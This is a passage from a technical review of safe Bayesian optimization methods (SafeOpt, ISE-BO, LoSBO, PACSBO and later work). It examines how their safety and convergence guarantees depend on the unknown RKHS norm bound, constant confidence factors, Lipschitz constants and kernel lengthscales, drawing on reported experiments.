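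However, a literal reading of the definition can shrink the benchmark to the seed alone. The definition allows data sets of any size, including ones with readings at unsafe settings, and the valid √β grows without limit as data accumulate. For example, with a squared exponential kernel and a threshold of 0, a data set could begin with an enormous number of exact readings at one unsafe setting. These readings push every prediction below 0, so they certify nothing. The data set then continues with exact readings at the seed until the seed's value is known to within ε. By then √β is so large that the lower end of the confidence interval stays below 0 at every other setting. This GP is well behaved but certifies only the seed, and a setting counts as reachable only if every well-behaved GP certifies it, so no other setting is reachable.

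The guarantee is then as empty as with L = ∞. A narrower definition, limited to data that a safe search could collect in a fixed number of tests, could avoid this, but the theorem would have to be proved again for that definition.

The bound on the number of tests has problems of its own. It involves the function

η(v) = ln 2 · exp(−c₁M²/v) · (1 − √(σ² / (2c₁v + σ²))), with c₁ = 1/(π ln 2),

where v is the model's variance, σ² is the noise variance and M limits the size of the GP's predictions. N_ε is the smallest N for which √β · η⁻¹(Cγ/N) ≤ ε, where C depends on the noise. Because v appears in the exponent, the bound grows exponentially as the target variance shrinks, whereas SafeOpt's grows like 1/ε² if β and γ are fixed. In the worked example, with M = 1 and 100 safe settings, the printed formula gives about 370 million tests, compared with 700,000 for SafeOpt.

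The exponential growth comes from the information score. Once the GP assigns a setting a high probability of being safe, another test there has almost no value, but the proof still requires the variance there to become small. In practice, the search may certify new settings long before the variance is that small.

The printed condition also appears to contain an error. It multiplies √β by the variance, but the benchmark's definition requires √β times the standard deviation to be at most ε. With this corrected, the same example needs more than 10⁸⁰ tests per stage even if √β stays at 2. If √β grows as the valid formula requires, no number of tests satisfies the condition when ε is small enough.

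In experiments, ISE-BO performed much better than its theory suggests. Bottero and colleagues ran it on 50 random functions over a two-dimensional square, with 100 tests each, and it did about as well as a version of SafeOpt with the GP-only rule. In four and six dimensions, when the noise differed between two halves of the domain, it did better than SafeOpt because its score accounts for the noise level. In a simulated pendulum task with a limit on the angular velocity, its exploration rule eventually certified the full true safe set, which is direct evidence that the GP-only rule can explore completely on a simple problem. These runs don't test the theorem, however.

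Bottero and colleagues acknowledge that the norm bound is hard to estimate and that users therefore usually set √β to a constant. They also note that the two scores compare best when the objective and the constraint have similar scales. ISE-BO can search a continuous range, but its theorems cover only a finite set of settings.

### What the public code does by default

The documentation of the public SafeOpt package lists `lipschitz=None` and `beta=2` among the defaults. With no Lipschitz constant, the code uses the GP's confidence intervals directly. The argument `beta` multiplies the standard deviation, so it corresponds to √β in this report's notation. An older package page, *Safe Bayesian optimization*, gives a default of 3.0, so two users who keep the default can get intervals of different widths.

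The SafeOpt repository describes its code as an adapted version of the algorithm, and it also includes the original 2015 method. If the user enters a Lipschitz constant, the code uses it for both the safe set and the expanders. According to a notice, the package is no longer actively maintained.

The user passes the constructor a GP that already contains the initial safe measurements, not a separate list of seeds, and the documentation describes the safe set as a result of the current confidence bounds. A noisy first reading may therefore fail to certify even the setting it came from. With k(x, x) = 1, a threshold of 0 and √β = 2, one reading certifies its own setting only if it is at least 0.20 for a noise variance of 0.01, or 2.83 for a noise variance of 1. Taking several readings at the seed before the search begins can solve this problem.

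Neither the safety guarantee nor the convergence guarantee of Theorem 1 applies when a user runs the package with its defaults. The convergence guarantee is lost because the code certifies settings without L. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on L, but it does require a valid √β, and Fiedler and colleagues warn that the usual heuristics for √β invalidate the guarantee. A user who knows B and the noise level can replace the constant `beta` with a valid formula, because the argument also accepts a function of the time step.

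## What happens to safety when the norm bound is unknown?

The valid formulas for √β all need the norm bound B, but nobody has found a reliable way to determine B for a real system. If B is too low, SafeOpt can become unsafe, and if it is too high, the search may never expand beyond its seeds. Several newer algorithms avoid B or estimate it from data, but each relies on a different assumption instead, and some lose part of the guarantees in Theorem 1.

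### Why engineering knowledge does not give B

An engineer may know a limit on how much a small change in a controller setting can change the tracking error, and that limit can supply a Lipschitz constant L. The norm also depends on much finer details of the function. On the dial with eleven positions, the smoothest function that falls from 1 at position 0 to −1 at position 0.3 has a norm of 3.48. A function that alternates between 0.05, −0.05 and 0.05 at positions 0, 0.1 and 0.2 has a norm of at least 3.57. If that function returns to −0.05 at position 0.3, its norm is at least 13. These ripples are smaller than the noise of 0.1 in the dial example, so an engineer could easily overlook them.

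Small ripples matter so much because the norm weights fast variation more heavily. For the squared exponential kernel with lengthscale l, the squared norm weights a wave with angular frequency ω in proportion to exp(l²ω²/2). With l = 0.5, a wave that completes one cycle over the dial counts about 140 times as much as a constant, and a wave with two cycles counts about 370 million times as much as a constant. To find B this way, an engineer would have to know the size of every fast component, even the faint ones.

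Fiedler and colleagues reviewed this and other ways of expressing the norm, such as a weighted sum of squared coefficients. These expressions are useful in theory, but the group knows of no practically relevant example of anyone using one to derive a value for B from realistic prior knowledge.

Measurements can show that B is too low, but never that it is high enough. Let m be the smoothest function that passes through a set of exact readings. Any other function f with the same values at the tested settings satisfies

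‖f‖ₖ² = ‖m‖ₖ² + ‖f − m‖ₖ².

The readings determine the first term but put no limit on the second, because f can do anything between the tested settings.

A user can still check B for obvious errors. If the noise never exceeds b, then after n readings

‖f‖ₖ² ≥ yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y − n b²/λ,

where λ is the noise variance in the GP formulas. This holds because the GP prediction minimizes the squared norm plus the squared misfit divided by λ, so f cannot do better on that sum. For example, readings of 1 at position 0 and −1 at position 0.3, with b = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001, rule out any norm below 3.18. A user who had entered B = 2 should stop the run. By then, however, the search may already have tested an unsafe setting.

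### Why implementations used a constant factor

Fiedler and colleagues report that every earlier implementation they know of replaced the valid factor with a heuristic. Berkenkamp and colleagues set √β to 2, Baumann and colleagues to 3, and Sukhija and colleagues to 4. Using a constant avoids the practical problems of the early formulas and removes the need for B.

Using a constant factor also loses both guarantees of Theorem 1, and the usual constants are far below what the determinant formula requires. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, a GP noise variance of 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the formula's noise term is already 3.7 after one reading. Factors of 2 and 3 are therefore too small even for B = 0, and a factor of 4 allows a norm of at most 0.28. A smaller factor may still work for a particular function, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

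Fiedler and colleagues object to choosing the constant by trying several values and keeping one that causes no violations, because there can be no trial period for a system that must not fail even once.

The first experiment measured how often intervals with √β = 2 contain the whole function. It used 100 functions with a norm of 10 from the squared exponential kernel and 10,000 data sets for each function, each with 100 readings at random settings and a noise variance of 0.01. On average, the intervals missed the function somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, which suggests that the constant worked well for some functions and very badly for others.

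### How often SafeOpt became unsafe

A missed interval does not always lead to an unsafe test, so Fiedler and colleagues also ran the search itself. They again used 100 functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times per function, starting from two safe settings. They call SafeOpt with the determinant formula Real-β-SafeOpt. Both the algorithm and the bound were already known, but the team had not found them combined in earlier work.

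| Version | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, √β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO, √β = 2 | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

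The last column shows how far the final choice got from the safety threshold toward the function's highest value. A later part of this section describes LoSBO.

Fiedler and colleagues singled out the worst function for √β = 2 because many of its runs were unsafe (2,862 of 10,000). The average is a better guide to the risk of a typical function, at least for functions generated this way.

With B = 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, the worst function still had 1,338 unsafe runs, when the algorithm was supposed to allow at most 100 at δ = 0.01. Averaged over all functions, 0.859% of runs were unsafe, which is below δ, so someone who checked only the average would have concluded that the guarantee held.

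These violations came from wrong intervals, not from the Lipschitz constant, which Fiedler and colleagues set to 1.1 times the steepest slope of each function. SafeOpt's Lipschitz rule can use a certified but untested setting to certify new ones, if the GP's interval there is high enough. If f dips between two tested settings, an interval that is too narrow can miss the dip.

With the correct B, none of the million runs was unsafe, but 30.4% never started. A large B can prevent a run from starting because it widens the confidence interval. With k(x, x) = 1, δ = 0.01 and a noise variance of 0.01, the half-width after one reading is 0.20 for √β = 2, 0.62 for B = 2.5, 1.37 for B = 10 and 2.36 for B = 20. With B = 20, a reading at the seed must be more than 2.36 above the threshold to certify even the seed's nearest neighbors. Further readings at the seed would narrow the interval, but each one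 uses up a test.

Doubling a correct norm bound B as a precaution preserves safety, but in this experiment it raised the share of runs that never started from 30.4% to 68.3%. Fiedler and colleagues add that users cannot easily tell which values are cautious, since they have no sense of what a norm of 10 or 20 means for their system.

### When the lengthscale is wrong

A value of B that is correct for one kernel can be too small for another, even if only the lengthscale differs. On a continuous range, a squared exponential curve with a lengthscale of 0.25 has an infinite norm under a squared exponential kernel with a lengthscale of 0.5, so no value of B is large enough. Under a Matérn kernel, the norm stays finite but can still grow. For ν = 3/2 and one parameter, making the lengthscale four times too long can multiply the norm by up to 8.

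Fiedler and colleagues tested this error by running Real-β-SafeOpt with a lengthscale four times too long on functions with a norm of 10, generated from a Matérn kernel. They report safety violations in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 out of 10,000 runs for the worst function. These figures contradict each other, because the worst function cannot have a lower rate (9.43%) than the average. Both figures appear in the preprint and in the published version. If either is correct, at least one function had violations in more than 9% of its runs, far above the intended 1%.

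When they instead made the lengthscale five times too short, both Real-β-SafeOpt and LoSBO performed worse than with one that was too long. In a third test, they kept the correct lengthscale but used a squared exponential kernel for functions from a Matérn kernel. Performance hardly changed, and they suspect that the lengthscale matters more than the type of kernel in this setting.

### LoSBO: safety without the GP

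Fiedler and colleagues conclude that safety should not depend on B at all. Their algorithm LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, uses the GP only to choose among safe settings. To certify them, it uses L and a limit b on the size of the noise:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ ∪ { x in D : yₜ₋₁ − b − L · d(xₜ₋₁, x) ≥ h }.

The rule takes the latest reading, subtracts the largest possible noise and the largest possible drop in f, and compares the result with the threshold. The rest of SafeOpt stays the same.

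If L and b are valid and every seed is safe, then every test is safe. The proof is the same induction as for SafeOpt, with a different middle step. If the rule adds a setting x at step t, then

f(x) ≥ f(xₜ₋₁) − L · d(xₜ₋₁, x) ≥ yₜ₋₁ − b − L · d(xₜ₋₁, x) ≥ h.

The first inequality uses the Lipschitz constant, the second uses the noise limit, and the third is the rule itself. The proof does not use √β, the kernel or B, so a user can change the kernel or the scaling factor during the run without affecting safety.

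This guarantee is deterministic. It holds for every possible sequence of noise values within the limit, so it has no failure probability δ.

On the dial, with b = 0.1 and L = 2, a first reading of 1.0 at position 0 certifies every position within 0.45 of it, so the safe set extends to position 0.4. With B = 2 and δ = 0.05, Real-β-SafeOpt would have a lower confidence bound of 0.47 at position 0 and would certify only positions 0.1 and 0.2.

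The proof uses only one side of the noise limit, since a reading that is too low merely makes the search more cautious. This helps with normal noise, which has no largest value. If b is three standard deviations, the chance that at least one of 100 readings is too high by more than b is 12.6%. With four standard deviations, it is 0.3%. For R-sub-Gaussian noise and a planned run of n tests, a user can choose

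b = R √(2 ln(n/δ)),

and the whole run is then safe with probability at least 1 − δ, by the union bound. For 100 tests and δ = 0.01, this b is 4.3 times R. The guarantee is no longer deterministic, but it still doesn't need B.

Fiedler and colleagues point out that the noise limit may also differ between settings or change over time. Any continuous, increasing function of distance can replace the term L · d if it starts at zero and limits how far f can fall.

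### What LoSBO gives up

LoSBO has no convergence theorem. SafeOpt's proof relies on narrow GP intervals to certify new settings and so enlarge the safe set. That step fails for LoSBO, which can certify new settings only from a single reading that is high enough, however narrow the intervals are.

Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore some functions properly, although they saw no such failure in their experiments. This can happen if the user subtracts 2b instead of b from each reading, as they suggest for avoiding false alarms. Suppose the seed at position 0 on the dial has a value of 0.25, the threshold is 0, L = 2 and b = 0.1. Readings there are at most 0.35, which leaves at most 0.15 after subtracting 0.2. LoSBO needs 0.2 to certify position 0.1, so it never leaves the seed. For any ε up to 0.05, SafeOpt's reachable set includes position 0.1 and possibly much better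 settings beyond it.

The same thing happens if the user subtracts b only once but sets it to 0.2 out of caution. Averaging would solve the problem, because the mean of many readings approaches 0.25 even if the noise limit is too high. Losalka and Scarlett's simple search from an earlier section averages readings and has a convergence guarantee, so a user can still have convergence when B is unknown.

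In the experiments, LoSBO scored 90.9% on the performance measure, compared with 82.45% for Real-β-SafeOpt, although Real-β-SafeOpt had the correct kernel, norm, Lipschitz constant L and noise variance. LoSBO could use the optimistic √β = 2 to guide its search because a wrong confidence interval no longer made it unsafe. But Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function, which a real user cannot do, so the experiments don't test how safe LoSBO is when an engineer has to guess L.

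Stenger and colleagues note that finding an upper bound on L in practice also "is not trivial". Estimating it from data requires tests that must themselves be safe. If L is set too low, LoSBO can be unsafe, just as SafeOpt can. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* leaves practitioners to judge the assumption case by case.

Like SafeOpt, LoSBO needs a grid. Fiedler and colleagues removed this limitation in a variant called LoS-GP-UCB. Each reading y certifies a ball of radius (y − b − h)/L around the tested setting as safe, and the variant runs GP-UCB inside the union of these balls. The safety proof stays the same. In one dimension, the variant did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than Real-β-SafeOpt. On functions with two, six and ten parameters, they compared it only with random search.

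### Estimating the norm from data

Other researchers keep SafeOpt's use of B but try to estimate it. *PACSBO* ("probably approximately correct safe Bayesian optimization"; Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) estimates B from the data collected during the run itself.

After each test, a neural network predicts the norm from the norm of the GP's current prediction and a measure of how densely the tests cover the range. The researchers train the network on artificial functions with known norms. The algorithm then checks the predicted norm against q random functions ρ₁, …, ρ_q that fit the readings so far. Each is a sum of kernel curves. The readings determine some of the coefficients, and the algorithm draws the others at random between −a and a.

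The theorem requires

B ≥ (1/q) Σⱼ ‖ρⱼ‖ₖ + w, with w = (largest − smallest possible norm) · √(ln(2/δ) / (2q)).

If this holds, B is at least ‖f‖ₖ with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of q independent, bounded numbers can be from its expected value. With q = 5,000 and δ = 0.1, w is 1.7% of the range of possible norms. If B is too low, the algorithm draws more random functions and eventually multiplies B by a safety factor.

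Instead of a known B, the guarantee relies on the assumption that the expected norm of the random functions is at least the norm of f. The probability 1 − δ covers only the computer's random draws, not the chance that this assumption is wrong.

A short calculation shows what the assumption requires. Suppose that the readings are exact, k(x, x) = 1, each random function has N kernel curves, and the algorithm has run n tests. The average squared norm of the random functions is then

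‖m‖ₖ² + (N − n) · (a²/3) · v,

where m is again the smoothest function through the data and v is the GP's remaining variance, averaged over the range. So the assumption can hold only if ‖f − m‖ₖ², the part of the squared norm that the data cannot limit, is no larger than the second term. With N = 100, a = 1 and five tests, the unseen part can have a norm of at most 5.6. With a = 0.04, the limit is about 0.23. The user no longer has to guess B, but has to choose N and a instead, and these numbers are no easier to derive from engineering knowledge.

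Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, especially if the true norm is very large, there are few tests and *a* is too small, so they recommend a large value of *a*. In their illustration with a true norm of 1, the method required an estimate of at least 5.71 after 5 tests, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The estimate improves with more data but is most cautious at the start, when a large *B* is most likely to keep the search from moving beyond its seeds.

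To reduce this caution, PACSBO also estimates separate norms for smaller regions around the tests. With the Matérn kernel that Tokmak and colleagues used, a function can have a smaller norm on part of the range than on all of it. With the squared exponential kernel on a continuous range, the exact norm would be the same on any interval as on the whole range, because the function's values on that interval determine it everywhere.

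In one simulated example, the true norm was 2, SafeOpt used B = 0.4, and PACSBO used a = 0.04. SafeOpt tested unsafe settings, while PACSBO corrected its estimate and stayed safe. Tokmak and colleagues attribute such corrections to the neural network, since the theorem has little value when a is too small. PACSBO also tuned a real pendulum on a rotating arm without a failure in 15 samples. This is weak evidence of safety, because 15 independent tests with a 5% risk of failure each would all succeed 46% of the time.

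The paper's theorem covers PACSBO's norm estimate at one step. The paper does not prove that the whole algorithm is safe and leaves that proof to future work.

### A safety theorem with an estimated norm

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) presents the successor to PACSBO, which does have such a theorem. The algorithm again draws random functions that fit the readings, but uses their largest norms instead of the average. The theorem assumes that, given the data at each step, the norm of f and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution, which can be unknown.

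The algorithm sorts the m norms, discards the r largest and uses the largest remaining one as B, unless its neural network suggests a higher value. It may discard r norms as long as

Σᵢ₌₀ʳ (m choose i) γⁱ (1 − γ)^(m−i) ≤ κ.

With confidence at least 1 − κ over the random draws, B is then at least ‖f‖ₖ with probability at least 1 − γ. For γ = 0.05 and κ = 0.01, 130 random functions are enough, and the algorithm may discard the largest norm. By symmetry, the norm of f is equally likely to have any rank among the 131 norms, so it exceeds the second-largest of the other 130 with probability 2/131, or about 1.5%.

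The safety theorem combines this estimate with the usual confidence intervals. With confidence at least 1 − κ, all tests in the run are safe with probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ). For γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this lower bound is about 94%. The method also uses B to limit how much f can change between settings, so it does not need a separate L. If B is too low, both the intervals and this limit are wrong.

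The main difficulty is the assumption about the distribution. A particular robot has one fixed function with one fixed norm. To treat that norm as a random draw, the user must think of the robot as one member of a population whose functions resemble the computer's random functions. The guarantee is then partly Bayesian, in the sense of the earlier section on probability. If this robot's norm is far higher than those of the random functions, the estimate will be too low nearly every time the engineer runs the search.

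The theorem also claims that its guarantee holds over all steps together, which is stronger than a guarantee for each step separately. An estimate that is high enough with probability 1 − γ at each step could still be too low at some point in a long run. The paper's proof sketch extends the guarantee to all steps by arguing that the estimates form a supermartingale, a process that never rises on average. By itself, this property limits how often the estimate becomes very high, but the danger is that it becomes too low. A user who does not want to rely on this argument can divide γ and κ by the number of tests. For 20 tests, the values above become 0.0025 and 0.0005, which requires about 4,000 random functions per step. This takes more computing time and generally gives a larger B, but it requires no extra tests.

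An implementer should also check that the GP formulas and the scaling factor use the same noise variance. The paper's GP formulas use σ², where σ describes the noise, but the printed scaling factor fits a noise variance of σ. With σ = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and one reading, the printed noise term is 0.37, but a GP with noise variance σ² needs 4.3.

Tokmak and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated robots and a real inverted pendulum, and report better performance and safety than with the existing methods they compared it with. Such tests can show that the estimates work well on these systems, but not that the assumption holds for a new one.

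### Responses since August 2025

Some later work still assumes a known B. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) extends safe search to several agents whose functions change over time. It requires a single B that is valid for every agent at every step, and uses B in place of L. Requiring a single B here is a stronger assumption than for one fixed function, because the user also has to anticipate how the functions will change.

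*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, from December 2025, relaxes the usual assumption that the noise is sub-Gaussian. It applies the sampling theory behind the 2025 norm estimate to the noise, but still assumes that the RKHS norm of every function is known. Its optimality theorem also guarantees a result after finitely many tests only if √β grows slowly enough, and in its robot arm experiment √β grows too fast, as explained in an earlier section.

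*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, from April 2026, derives its bounds directly from random functions instead of using B, but its guarantee is only the Bayesian, per-step one described earlier.

*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (May 2026) returns to estimating the norm. Superconvergence means that kernel predictions improve faster than usual with more data if the function is smoother than the kernel requires. A user who knows how fast they improve can extrapolate from the norm of the prediction to the norm of the function. In one example, the paper fits a function from 50 data points and checks the resulting error bound on a fine grid. Estimating the norm is harder during a safe search, which can take data only from settings it has already certified and needs a valid bound before it can certify more.

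In September 2026, Stenger and colleagues still described valid bounds as often conservative and dependent on a known or estimated norm and the right kernel. They also stressed that safety depends strongly on the GP's other parameters, citing a 2019 study that found safety violations when these were wrong. They added that it is not always clear how to choose these parameters for a truly unknown function. So a method that estimates B but takes the lengthscale as given solves only part of the problem.
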